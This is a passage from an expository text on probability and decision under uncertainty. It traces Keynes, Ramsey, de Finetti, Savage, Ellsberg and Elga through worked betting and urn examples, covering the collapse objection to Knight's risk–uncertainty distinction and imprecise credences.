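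He also distinguished the weight of evidence from the precision of an estimate. Suppose a parcel weighs between 5 and 9 kilograms, most probably about 7, and we then learn that it weighs either 5 or 9. We have more evidence, but our best guess is now likely to be less accurate.

### What weight should do to a decision

Weight is most clearly useful in deciding whether to gather more evidence. Suppose a ticket pays $1 for correctly naming the colour of the next ball drawn. The ticket is worth 50 cents for either urn. Looking inside the counted urn does not raise the ticket's value, but someone who looks inside the uncounted urn can name the more common colour and win about 62% of the time, so the look is worth about 12 cents.

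Keynes agreed that when knowledge is slight the best action is often to acquire more, but he knew of no principle for deciding when to stop, and called this "a very confusing problem". The decision is easy in the ticket example because we have a probability for every possible mix of balls and can put a price on looking. A government deciding how much more to learn about a neighbour's intentions usually has no such probabilities and no such price.

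It is harder to say what weight should do when nobody can learn more. Should a person who must bet once, without looking, prefer the counted urn? Keynes was inclined to say yes. He even wrote down a formula that multiplies a possible gain by

c = 2pw / ((1 + q)(1 + w)),

where p is the probability of the gain, q is 1 − p, and w is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the prize is $90 and that w is 1 for the counted urn and 1/2 for the uncounted one. The expected value is $45 for both, but the formula values the bets at $30 and $20. Both figures are below $45 because the formula also penalises the risk of losing.

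Keynes did not trust this formula. We have no basis for setting w at 1/2 rather than 1/3, and he doubted that a more complicated function would solve the problem. He concluded that people may have to judge the whole situation directly.

Broad suggested a reason to care about weight. He supposed that every event has a set of conditions that would make it certain to happen or certain not to. If we know only a few of them, the missing ones may count strongly against what we expect, so we should hesitate to treat a high probability on thin evidence as near certainty. But this does not show that the uncounted urn is a worse bet, because its unknown mix is as likely to help the bettor as to hurt him. Keynes's preference for the counted urn still needs a defence, since paying more for that urn does not improve the chance of winning a single draw.

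### What induction needs from the world

Keynes thought that repeated observations can make a generalisation more probable only if it already has some probability above zero. The weight of the evidence does not explain this increase. In *Pure Induction*, a chapter of the *Treatise*, he gave the example of the belief that the sun will rise every morning for the next million years. Past sunrises support this belief only if it already has some probability from another source, and if the sun could fail to rise tomorrow were the belief false.

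The arithmetic shows both conditions at work. Let p be the starting probability, and let r be the chance that each new case fits the generalisation even if it is false. After n fitting cases, the probability is

p / (p + (1 − p) × r^n).

If p is one in a thousand and r is 0.9, a hundred fitting cases raise the probability to about 97%. If p is zero, the probability stays at zero after any number of cases, and if r is 1, the cases never raise it.

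Keynes looked for the starting probability in the structure of nature. He supposed that the countless visible properties of things arise from a limited number of underlying ones, which tie them together in groups. The marks by which we recognise a swan might then belong to the same group as its white feathers. Because the number of groups is limited, the probability that they do is above zero before we look at any swans. If there were infinitely many properties, all independent of one another, we could have no such starting probability.

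Keynes also thought scientists usually assume that causes have separate, stable effects that add up. If every arrangement of things followed its own law, nature might still be perfectly regular, but we could not use one arrangement to predict how another would behave.

To avoid circular reasoning, Keynes assumed only a probability above zero that variety in nature is limited, which experience could then raise. He admitted that he had no fully adequate grounds even for this assumption, and hoped that our confidence came from "some valid principle darkly present to our minds".

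Ramsey objected that, if "property" has its widest logical meaning, Keynes's assumption of limited variety implies that the world contains only finitely many things. A limited stock of basic properties can distinguish only a limited number of classes, and infinitely many things would form infinitely many classes. But Keynes had said that he did not mean to limit the number of things that differ only in being separate things. His assumption avoids the objection if it concerns only kinds of quality, though he never defined those precisely.

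### The uncertain future in 1937

Keynes applied similar doubts to investment in his economics. In his 1937 article, he ranked examples by how uncertain they were. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. His examples of uncertain matters included war, the price of copper, the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the date at which a new invention would become obsolete, and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970.

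People still have to act, and Keynes described three conventions they use. They assume that the present is a better guide to the future than past experience suggests, and they ignore possible changes they know nothing about. They assume that existing prices and output reflect a correct view of future prospects. They also copy the majority because they distrust their own judgement.

Each person is then copying people who are copying others, so opinion can change violently with little new evidence. Keynes thought that people hold money partly because they distrust their own forecasts. When the conventions fail, they want more cash and demand a higher rate of interest to part with it. The prices of houses, factories and other assets fall, and firms build fewer new ones.

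Keynes wrote of the matters he called uncertain that "we simply do not know". He may have meant that they have no numerical probability, that nobody can even rank their probabilities, or that they have no probability at all.

The last reading is hard to reconcile with the *Treatise*, where Keynes found it difficult to believe that there is no logical relation between evidence and conclusion whenever we cannot find a number. Ramsey was more willing to say that there is none. He held that the fact that Napoleon was a great general gives no probability, numerical or otherwise, to the claim that Ramsey's own carpet is blue.

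Dow distinguishes probabilities that have numbers, those we can only rank, and those we cannot compare at all. Keynes's 1937 examples are best read as probabilities without numbers, some of which we can rank. On any evidence, war within twenty years is at least as probable as war within ten, and news of rearmament would normally make war more probable, so Keynes overstates the case when he writes "We simply do not know."

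The usual expected-value calculation requires a numerical probability. Suppose a mine costs $40 million and will return $100 million if copper is expensive in twenty years, and nothing otherwise. If the evidence supports only a probability of expensive copper between 0.2 and 0.7, the expected result ranges from a loss of $20 million to a gain of $30 million, and the company cannot decide whether to dig by calculation alone.

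Knight would have reached the same result for this mine because there are too few similar cases. But the two men disagreed about what statistics can do. For Keynes, more evidence can make a numerical probability impossible to calculate. He described how the historian Edward Gibbon used mortality tables to work out how long he was likely to live. If a doctor had then examined Gibbon, the tables would no longer have fitted what Gibbon knew, and he could not have calculated a new figure.

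Dow contrasts Keynes's degrees of uncertainty with Knight's "binary focus", but Knight also allowed for degrees between well-sorted fire risks and unique decisions. She also traces Keynes's view of uncertainty to his belief that the physical and social worlds are "organic", meaning that laws for the parts need not govern the whole. This belief fits his economics better than his account of induction, in which he thought we had direct assurance that limited variety holds for the objects of experience.

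### Ramsey's objection

Ramsey's most damaging criticism came in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", where he wrote of Keynes's logical relations, "I do not perceive them". He suspected that other people did not either, since they agreed so little about which relation connects any two statements. Patrick Suppes, in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, notes that this argument is psychological, because it concerns what people notice in their own minds. He adds that hardly anyone now defends a view like Keynes's.

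In *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, Franklin (2001) defends the view that probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion. He argues that people who disagree about a starting probability usually have different background information. This is the best answer to Ramsey's point about disagreement, because Keynes's relation depends on the evidence, so two people with different evidence are talking about different relations. Keynes could also reply that he never expected people to agree on a number where none exists. As for whether we can perceive such relations, Keynes observed that even in an ordinary proof we have to recognise directly that the conclusion follows from the premises.

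The reply is weaker where evidence is scarce. Franklin also argues that starting probabilities are imprecise or carry little weight, so moderate disagreement about them does not matter. That is plausible for an insurer with records of 100,000 houses, which would soon outweigh any reasonable starting probability. For a European war, the estimate depends mostly on the starting probability, and people who read the same newspapers may still disagree.

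Keynes later gave up part of his position. In a 1931 reply, quoted in *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014), he accepted that the rules of probability are rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent, as Ramsey had argued with his theory of betting. "So far I yield to Ramsey", he wrote. Ramsey had also defended induction as a useful mental habit, but Dow notes that Keynes did not accept this as a justification. Someone who expects the sun not to rise tomorrow, and bets consistently on that expectation, breaks no rule of consistency, but Keynes still wanted to be able to call that person unreasonable.

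## The argument that any uncertainty can be given a probability

Economists later turned Ramsey's rules of consistency against Knight. Their argument, the collapse objection, is that Knight's distinction disappears because people can express every uncertainty as a probability. It has three premises:

1. For every event, a rational person has one price at which they would take either side of a bet on it.
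2. It is irrational to have prices that expose a person to a sure loss.
3. Prices that avoid a sure loss obey the laws of probability.

According to this argument, every event has a probability for that person, whether it is a war or a house fire, so risk and uncertainty do not differ in kind.

The prices are for tickets that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, where 1 stands for a small sum such as a dollar. Someone whose price for a war ticket is 0.40 would be willing to buy or issue one for 40 cents.

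### How a bookmaker can guarantee a profit

Suppose a person pays 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if war comes, and another 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it does not. The person spends 1.20 and gets back 1 whether or not war comes, a loss of 0.20. If the person would instead sell each ticket for 0.40, a bookmaker can buy both for 0.80 and collect 1, so the person again loses 0.20. The person avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

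The same reasoning gives the addition rule. Suppose the person's price is 0.10 for a ticket on war starting in the next ten years, and 0.20 for one on war starting in the ten years after that. Their price for a ticket on war starting at any time in the twenty years must be 0.30. If it were 0.35, a bookmaker could sell them that ticket and buy the two shorter ones from them for 0.30. The payments on the tickets would cancel out whatever happened, and the person would lose 0.05.

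The multiplication rule comes from conditional bets, which the parties call off if some condition fails. Suppose a war ticket costs 0.30 and a ticket on rationing, refunded if there is no war, costs 0.50. A ticket on both war and rationing must then cost 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. If the person would pay 0.20 for it, the bookmaker sells it to them and buys from them the rationing ticket for 0.50 and half a war ticket for 0.15. If there is no war, the person refunds the 0.50. If war comes, the half ticket pays the bookmaker 0.50, and the other two tickets cancel out. The bookmaker gains 0.05 in every case.

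Obeying these rules also ensures that no combination of bets at the person's prices loses money in every case. Each bet has an expected value of zero by the person's own numbers, so every combination does too, whereas a combination that always lost money would have a negative expected value. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the result in both directions in 1937, as *De Finetti on Uncertainty* recounts. Premise 3 is therefore mathematically sound, but it applies only to people who have a single price for each ticket.

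### Belief as a basis for action

The bets are meant to measure beliefs. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) measured the strength of a belief by how far a person would act on it. He rejected the idea that it is the strength of a feeling, because nobody feels strongly about the things they take for granted.

In one of his examples, a walker at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. The surer the walker is, the less trouble they will take to go and ask. Suppose that arriving at the right place rather than the wrong one is worth $50 to the walker, who would accept at most $10 worth of trouble to ask. If p is the walker's degree of belief in the road, asking and not asking are equally good when

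$50 − $10 = p × $50,

so p is 0.8.

Ramsey knew that money bets measure belief imperfectly, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person, some people love or hate gambling, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. He therefore replaced money with a person's preferences among possible outcomes. He did not think betting was too special a case, because "all our lives we are in a sense betting"; for example, someone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

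Ramsey did not claim much precision for his system. It assumes that people always do what they think most likely to get them what they want. He compared this to Newtonian mechanics, which is useful although false. He left the mathematics unfinished because he thought completing it would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid to only two.

De Finetti developed a similar theory in the late 1920s without knowing of Ramsey's, and later spent fifteen years as an actuary at an Italian insurance company. His main treatise opens with the claim that "probability does not exist", by which he meant that it exists only in people's minds. He thought every event was a single case, including each toss of a coin. On this view, an insurer of 100,000 houses makes 100,000 separate bets, and doesn't need a group of similar houses to give each one a probability. His followers pointed out that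 Lloyd's had been willing to insure against the capture of the Loch Ness Monster.

### Savage's theorem

The betting argument requires a bookmaker, and many people never deal with one. The American statistician Leonard Savage removed this requirement by starting from a person's choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) considered a person choosing among "acts", each of which determines what the person will get in each possible state of the world. He proposed seven postulates about such choices, four of which contain most of the substance.

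The first postulate has two parts. Completeness requires that, for any two acts, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires the preferences to form a consistent ranking. When Savage noticed that he preferred one act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and he found it easy to reverse one of the preferences.

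Savage's other famous postulate comes from what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman considering a property before a presidential election decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. The formal version concerns acts that differ only if some event happens. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2007), in *Probabilities in Economic Modeling*, illustrate it with a horse race. If Horse A wins, one gamble gives you a trip to Paris and another gives you a trip to London. If it loses, both give you a trip to Philadelphia. If you prefer the Paris gamble, you must still prefer it when the trip you get if Horse A loses changes to Montreal in both gambles. Daniel Ellsberg later described choices between known and unknown odds that break this rule.

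Two more postulates separate tastes from beliefs. For example, someone who would rather bet on war than on peace when the prize is $10 must also prefer the war bet when the prize is a holiday. The remaining postulates are mainly technical.

Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven of his postulates behaves as though they had a probability for every event and a utility, or numerical value, for every result, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. Only one set of probabilities fits the person's choices.

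We can find a person's probability of war by asking which of two bets for the same prize they prefer. The first wins if war comes, and the second wins if a ball drawn at random from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 has a number up to 30. If they choose the war bet, but switch to the urn when 31 also wins, their probability of war lies between 0.30 and 0.31. An urn with more balls narrows this range. Completeness guarantees that the person has an answer to each question.

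Savage thought his postulates were a crude description of how people behave. He mainly wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency". He limited this use to what he called small worlds, because nobody could plan a whole life this way.

### Friedman's case against Knight

Other researchers were less cautious. *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* (Zappia, 2022) describes how quickly decision theorists adopted Savage's theorem. Economists at the Cowles Commission, a research group that wanted to make economics more mathematical, had close links with Savage. One of its directors, Tjalling Koopmans, wrote that such postulates "seem unobjectionable".

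Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage in the 1940s, used this idea to reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty in his 1976 textbook *Price Theory*. In a passage that John Kay quotes for SUERF, Friedman reasoned that "we may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". LeRoy and Singell later explained the connection with Savage, arguing that anyone who denies that people have subjective probabilities must also deny that people can choose consistently among lotteries.

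Friedman's argument works against the view that people cannot assign probabilities to unique events, but Knight accepted that they can. Friedman's claim that people act as if they assigned probabilities is about how they choose, so it leaves open what those probabilities are based on.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

The first premise, that a rational person has one price for each bet, is much less secure than the mathematics. Consider someone who would pay up to 0.20 for a war ticket and would issue one for no less than 0.60. At any price in between, they decline to bet. Issuing a war ticket for 0.60 has the same result as buying a no-war ticket for 0.40, since the person gains 0.60 if peace lasts and loses 0.40 if it doesn't. Their prices are therefore as follows:

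| Ticket | Buys for up to | Sells for no less than |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| No war | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A bookmaker loses money by selling this person both tickets, which brings in at most 0.60 and pays out 1, or by buying both, which costs at least 1.40 and returns 1. More complicated combinations also fail. Every bet the person accepts would have a positive expected value if the probability of war were 0.40, so no set of these bets can lose money in every case. The person is safe from a sure loss without having a single price, so the collapse objection doesn't give them a probability.

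The British statistician Cedric Smith developed a theory of such prices in 1961. In an example quoted in *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he regarded sun as between two and four times as probable as rain, and saw no need to be more precise. Keynes had already noticed that a broker who names a premium shows only that they think the probability is lower than the premium. In the table's terms, the premium is a selling price.

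Separate buying and selling prices also fit ordinary trading better. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a woman who owns 100 shares in Intel. If she has one probability for each possible future of the company, there is exactly one price, ignoring trading costs, at which she would neither buy nor sell. But most shareholders would leave their holdings alone over a range of prices.

Insurance works in a similar way. Suppose a merchant will pay up to 0.45 for cover against war, and an insurer will sell it for no less than 0.60, so they do not trade. If each had a single price and the merchant's were even slightly higher, they would trade. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, use this to explain why it is hard to buy private insurance against terrorism or new diseases. The evidence is only suggestive, because losses in such cases are also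 huge and far from independent.

Another good reason for separate prices is that the other side may know more. If a person offers to take either side of a war bet at 0.40, someone with access to secret telegrams will choose the winning side. In Knight's urn example, the man who didn't know the mix lost to the seller who did. Subjectivists can reply that the offer of a bet is evidence, and that a sensible person changes their probability when they receive it. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that a person's price depends on who offers the bet and no longer measures only what they believed beforehand.

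Even a single price for a bet may not measure belief. Suppose someone gives war a probability of 0.50 but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them in wartime, because the shops will be empty. They will pay only $0.33 for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a war, and $0.67 for one that pays $1 if there is not. These prices add up to $1 and allow no sure loss, but they don't match the person's probabilities. Savage's postulates exclude this case by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. Gilboa and colleagues note that the postulates separating tastes from beliefs are restrictive when someone's health or survival is at stake.

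### What de Finetti and Savage conceded

De Finetti and Savage discussed Smith's theory in a long 1962 paper in Italian. They accepted that there is a "non-betting zone" between a person's two prices. An insurer may stick to the fields it knows, and people may refuse to bet on subjects they feel incompetent to judge. They regretted giving the impression that a reasonable person should always be ready to bet, and added that they did not intend to be always ready themselves. Savage admitted he found it hard to insist on an exact number for the probability of a war in the near future.

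Neither man concluded that the probability itself is a range. They compared a vague opinion to a triangle whose area we have too little information to work out. The triangle still has a definite area, and a person may likewise have a definite opinion that we know only imperfectly. This comparison resembles Ramsey's mountain hidden in mist, and it assumes that an exact opinion exists, which Smith denied. It isn't obvious that a person who has never compared war with draws from an urn already has an exact opinion, in the way that an unmeasured triangle already has an area.

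De Finetti's better objection was that a range needs two exact limits. Someone who can't say whether their probability of war is 0.38 or 0.41 can hardly be sure that it lies between exactly 0.20 and 0.60. He wrote in 1975 that specifying the limits seemed even more imprecise than giving one number. This is a difficulty for anyone who takes the range as an exact picture of a state of mind. It matters less for prices, because a person can pick two cautious prices and keep to them without supposing that their opinion has exact limits.

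Savage also considered dropping completeness, so that some pairs of acts would have no ranking. He saw that this would reflect feelings of indecision, but guessed that it "would prove a blind alley". Without completeness, his method no longer guarantees a single probability for each event. *The Measurement of Belief* observes that the formal theories of Ramsey, de Finetti, Savage and their successors have almost all tended to guarantee a unique probability distribution.

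Gilboa and colleagues give a good reason to doubt completeness. Someone offered chocolate or vanilla ice cream knows at once which they prefer, but a woman choosing between two pension plans has to work out what might happen to her health and her employer before she has any preference. She can't discover her probabilities by looking at her preferences, because she needs the probabilities to form those preferences.

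### Consistent numbers without grounds

Even someone who has a single, consistent probability for every event may be badly wrong. Imagine an insurer that has seen the records of 300 fires a year among 100,000 houses but puts the probability of a fire at 0.03% instead of 0.3%. It charges each owner $60, collects $6 million and pays out about $60 million. Its prices still obey the laws of probability, and no bookmaker can guarantee it a loss, since it is logically possible that no house will burn.

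Gilboa and colleagues make the same point about a university admissions officer who gives applicants from a certain school a high chance of success, although students from that school have consistently failed. Savage's postulates allow this belief, along with any number of superstitions. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the postulates do not help someone decide which probabilities are reasonable. Ramsey, who was aware of the problem, wanted beliefs to agree with the facts as well as with one another, and remarked that it may be better to be right sometimes than never.

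For a frequentist, the conclusion of the collapse objection is therefore true but irrelevant. *The Limits of Numerical Probability* quotes Richard von Mises's complaint that subjectivists treat "I presume that these cases are equally probable" as equivalent to "These cases are equally probable". Acting as if the probability of war were 0.30 does not teach a person anything about the war. Knight asked what such a number is based on, and consistency does not establish that.

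De Finetti came close to accepting a version of Knight's distinction in a 1967 textbook on insurance. He suggested that what Knight called risks are cases where people's probabilities differ only slightly, so they can agree on a premium. He thought the distinction was a matter of degree and that Knight had drawn the line too sharply.

His own theory of learning explains why people sometimes agree. If they regard a set of cases as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results makes no difference to them, their probabilities should move towards the recorded frequency as records build up, unless they were certain of the rate beforehand. Suppose two people start with very different opinions. One person's opinion counts as much as two past cases, one of which had the bad outcome. The other's counts as much as 100 past cases, ten of them bad. Each gets a new probability by adding the real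 records to these imaginary ones.

| Records | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 fires among 100,000 houses | 0.30% | 0.31% |
| War in one of four comparable periods | 33% | 11% |

They would set premiums of about $602 and $619 on a $200,000 house, and could easily agree on a price. Their probabilities for the war remain far apart, and neither has broken a rule. The rows differ in degree, as de Finetti said, but the difference is large enough to determine whether a probability reflects the records or the person's starting opinion.

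People can agree without having good grounds for their view. Keynes's investors copy one another, so they may agree closely on the prospects of a new industry without any of them knowing much about it.

### Why people may need a number anyway

Defenders of the collapse objection can reply that people have to act even when they have no good grounds for a number. The $40 million copper mine, which would bring in $100 million if copper is expensive, makes money on average when the probability of expensive copper is above 0.40. A company that digs acts as if the probability were at least 0.40, and a company that doesn't acts as if it were at most 0.40. Kay argues that "I don't know" is usually the rational response to uncertainty, but a company that says so and doesn't dig has still made a choice.

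One decision shows only which side of 0.40 the company is on. Over several decisions, refusing to settle on a number can be expensive. Suppose the person with separate prices can buy a war ticket for 0.45 today and a no-war ticket for 0.45 tomorrow. They decline both, since their limits are 0.20 and 0.40. The two tickets would have cost 0.90 and paid 1, so the person has passed up a certain gain of 0.10. Anyone who acts on a single probability would buy at least one of the tickets, because they would buy the first if they put the probability of war above 0.45 and the second if they put it below 0.55.

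The person can answer that they would have bought both tickets together, and that declining the second was no mistake once the first offer had passed. They are also no poorer than before, unlike the person who paid 1.20 for tickets worth 1. But if they knew both offers were coming, they should have planned for them together, and buying both tickets was certain to leave them better off than buying neither. Savage treated a whole plan as one decision. In the preface to his second edition he wrote that the study of plans that no other plan beats leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. Under fairly mild conditions, any such plan is the best one given some probability of war.

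This is a strong reason for a company to settle on one number when it plans many related decisions, but it is no reason to choose any particular number. One company may put the probability of expensive copper at 0.45 and dig, while a rival with the same reports puts it at 0.35 and does not. Both are consistent, and neither can show from the reports that the other is mistaken. The fire records, by contrast, are enough to show that the insurer charging $60 is mistaken.

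## Ambiguity: known outcomes with unknown chances

By Savage's theorem, anyone whose choices satisfy his postulates acts on a single probability for each event. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which many reasonable people neither satisfy the postulates nor wish to. He called the kind of uncertainty behind these choices ambiguity.

### The urn of 90 balls

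An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that the bettor does not know. Someone draws one ball at random. Ellsberg considered four bets:

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 60 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 30 and 90 |
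| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 |

Most people he asked preferred Red to Black, and also preferred Black or yellow to Red or yellow. Both times they chose the bet for which they knew the number of winning balls.

No set of probabilities for the three colours fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Someone who prefers Red to Black must think that r > b. Someone who prefers Black or yellow to Red or yellow must think that

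b + y > r + y,

and taking y from both sides leaves b > r, which contradicts the first choice. A dislike of risk cannot explain the contradiction, because all four bets have the same two results and a bettor only has to ask which gives the better chance of $100. The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, since the bets in each pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow.

Ellsberg's other example resembles Keynes's pair of urns. The first urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. If p is the probability they assign to drawing red from the second urn, preferring the first urn when red wins requires p < 1/2, and preferring it when black wins requires 1 − p < 1/2. These cannot both be true.

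Ellsberg put these hypothetical questions mostly to economists and statisticians at seminars. He wanted considered choices, so he showed people which postulate they were breaking and let them think again. Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu kept to the postulates. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Savage himself broke them and did not change his mind. Savage later wrote to de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in what Ellsberg was trying to say. The answers are good evidence that experts can break the postulates on reflection, but they don't show how common this is. A minority preferred the bets with unknown odds, and Ellsberg thought these people no less reasonable.

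### Sets of probabilities and two rules for using them

Many philosophers and economists responded by using imprecise credences, which are degrees of belief represented by a range or set of probabilities instead of a single number. For Ellsberg's urn, the natural set contains every combination in which red has probability 1/3, black has some probability between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. Separate ranges for each colour would leave out the fact that black and yellow together always have probability 2/3.

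*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against imprecise credences, but it gives an example that makes them attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. To estimate the probability that the next object is toothpaste, we have no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to rely on. A cleverer person with the same evidence would have no better basis for choosing between 18% and 54%. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Elga quotes, calls imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

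A set of probabilities does not by itself determine which bet to take. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed judging each act by its worst expected value across the set and choosing the act whose worst value is highest. Applied to dollars, the rule gives these values for Ellsberg's bets:

| Bet | Expected value across the set | Worst expected value | Ellsberg's own rule, with confidence 1/4 |
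|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 to $66.67 | $0 | $8.33 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 to $100 | $33.33 | $41.67 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The worst-case rule ranks Red above Black, and Black or yellow above Red or yellow, as most of Ellsberg's subjects did. The worst mix for Black has no black balls, while the worst mix for Red or yellow has no yellow ones. The rule avoids the contradiction by using different probabilities for different bets.

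The last column shows the milder rule that Ellsberg suggested. The bettor picks a best estimate, such as equal numbers of black and yellow balls, and takes a weighted average of the bet's value under that estimate and its worst value. The more they trust the estimate, the more weight it gets. The rule reproduces the usual choices unless the bettor is certain of the estimate.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed another rule in the 1980s, under which a person leaves the status quo only if every probability in the set favours the change. The rule fits the shareholder who neither buys nor sells Intel shares over a range of prices. It does not reproduce Ellsberg's choices, because some probabilities in the set favour Red and others favour Black. Someone who already holds either ticket therefore keeps it.

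The two rules can differ on the copper mine, which on average loses money if the probability of expensive copper is 0.2 and makes money if it is 0.7. A company that has decided nothing will not dig under either rule. But suppose the directors have approved the mine and can still cancel for free. They should cancel under the worst-case rule. Under Bewley's rule they should carry on, because digging is now the status quo and makes money on average if the probability is 0.7. Bewley's rule may describe companies well, but it is weak advice, since the decision depends on what the directors happened to do before.

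### Raiffa's coin

The statistician Howard Raiffa, who felt guilty about his own Ellsberg choices, argued in 1961 that a coin removes the reason for them. Suppose you must bet on the urn of unknown mix and can choose the colour. Toss a fair coin, and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If a proportion p of the balls is red, your chance of winning is

(1/2 × p) + (1/2 × (1 − p)) = 1/2

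for every p. The unknown urn is now as good as the counted one, and nobody has a reason to pay more for the counted urn.

Raiffa made a similar argument about the urn of 90 balls. Someone with the usual preferences should prefer a coin toss between the tickets "Red" and "Black or yellow" to one between "Black" and "Red or yellow", because it gives them the ticket they prefer whichever way the coin lands. But both tosses give an even chance of $100 whether the ball is red, black or yellow, so the person prefers one of two identical gambles.

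Ellsberg answered in his doctoral dissertation that Raiffa had either changed the choice or assumed a preference that was not compelling. The worst-case rule supports the first objection. Any mix that lowers the value of Black raises the value of Red or yellow, so tossing a coin to choose between them protects the bettor. The toss has a worst-case expected value of $50, while the two tickets alone have worst-case expected values of $0 and $33.33. A person who follows the rule can therefore regard Raiffa's two gambles as equal and still prefer Red to Black when there is no coin.

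This saves the rule from inconsistency but concedes the practical point, since most people can toss a coin. The remaining defence is that the coin helps only someone who judges the whole gamble before the toss and then stands by the result. Once the coin has landed, the bettor holds a ticket on one colour, and its worst expected value is zero again.

### Elga's two bets

Someone with separate buying and selling prices can turn down two war tickets that would together have brought a certain gain. Elga built on such cases to argue that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences. He supposed that you will receive two offers, one right after the other:

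- Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains tomorrow and loses $10 if it does not.

You know about both offers in advance, you learn nothing about the weather between them, and you care only about money. Taking both bets guarantees you $5. Someone with a single probability of rain takes Bet A if that probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and so always takes at least one. But suppose your credence in rain is the range from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and that of Bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If you judge each bet separately by its lowest expected value, you refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5. Elga thought no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

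Elga considered several ways out. You could bet as if your probability were the middle of the range, 45%, but then a ticket paying $100 on rain is worth exactly $45 to you, and it is hard to see why you objected to a precise credence. You could let your refusal of Bet A narrow your credence to between 60% and 80%, so that you then accept Bet B, but by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain. Or you could plan to take Bet B whenever you have refused Bet A. Against this, Elga imagined Sally, who faces Bet B sometimes after refusing Bet A and sometimes with no earlier offer. She cares only about money, and her choice has the same financial consequences in both cases, so he argued that she cannot be required to accept in one but not the other.

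Two years later, Elga (2012) withdrew part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows the worst-case rule and looks ahead will see that refusing Bet A leads to refusing Bet B and ending with nothing. If they accept Bet A, they will then want Bet B as well, because adding it replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a sure gain of $5, so they accept both. Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and he credits them with explaining his mistake.

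Looking ahead does not help Bewley's rule in the same way. Someone who has accepted Bet A, and treats holding it as the status quo, will not add Bet B, because adding it would be worse if the probability of rain were 10%. The rule needs a plan that covers both bets. Taking both beats taking neither at every probability, so the person adopts that plan, which becomes the status quo. They then keep to it because dropping Bet B halfway would look worse at an 80% probability of rain.

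Elga's argument about Sally still applies to anyone who relies on plans, because he denies that past plans can matter to a person who cares only about money. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, answer that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Their argument is better than Elga's when someone knows of both offers beforehand, because that person can compare whole plans before choosing. Elga has shown that a rule applied to one bet at a time can waste money, which is a weaker conclusion than he wanted.

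### Learning that widens an opinion

Another objection is that information can make imprecise credences less precise. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. You see neither. Your credence in heads is exactly 1/2, and your credence in red covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Your friend then says, truthfully, that the results match, meaning either heads and red or tails and black. If the proportion of red balls is p, the probability of heads is now

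(1/2 × p) / (1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p)) = p.

Since p could be anything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads has spread from exactly 1/2 to that whole range. Statisticians call this dilation. If your friend had said that the results did not match, the probability of heads would have been 1 − p, which is just as vague. You could therefore have known before your friend spoke that either answer would make your credence in heads this imprecise.

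A fair reply about belief is that, after the announcement, heads and red are either both true or both false, so your credence in one can't be more precise than your credence in the other. You never had a precise credence in red, so your friend's announcement makes your credence in heads imprecise too.

The reply works less well for decisions. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 45 cents. Before the announcement it is worth 50 cents, so you would gain 5 cents on average by buying it. Afterwards its worst expected value is zero, so you would refuse it under the worst-case rule. If you can choose whether to listen, under that rule you should pay up to 5 cents to keep your friend quiet. In his errata, Elga credits the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing that the worst-case rule can make people pay to avoid relevant information. Someone with a single probability never needs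 to do this, because they can always ignore what they hear.

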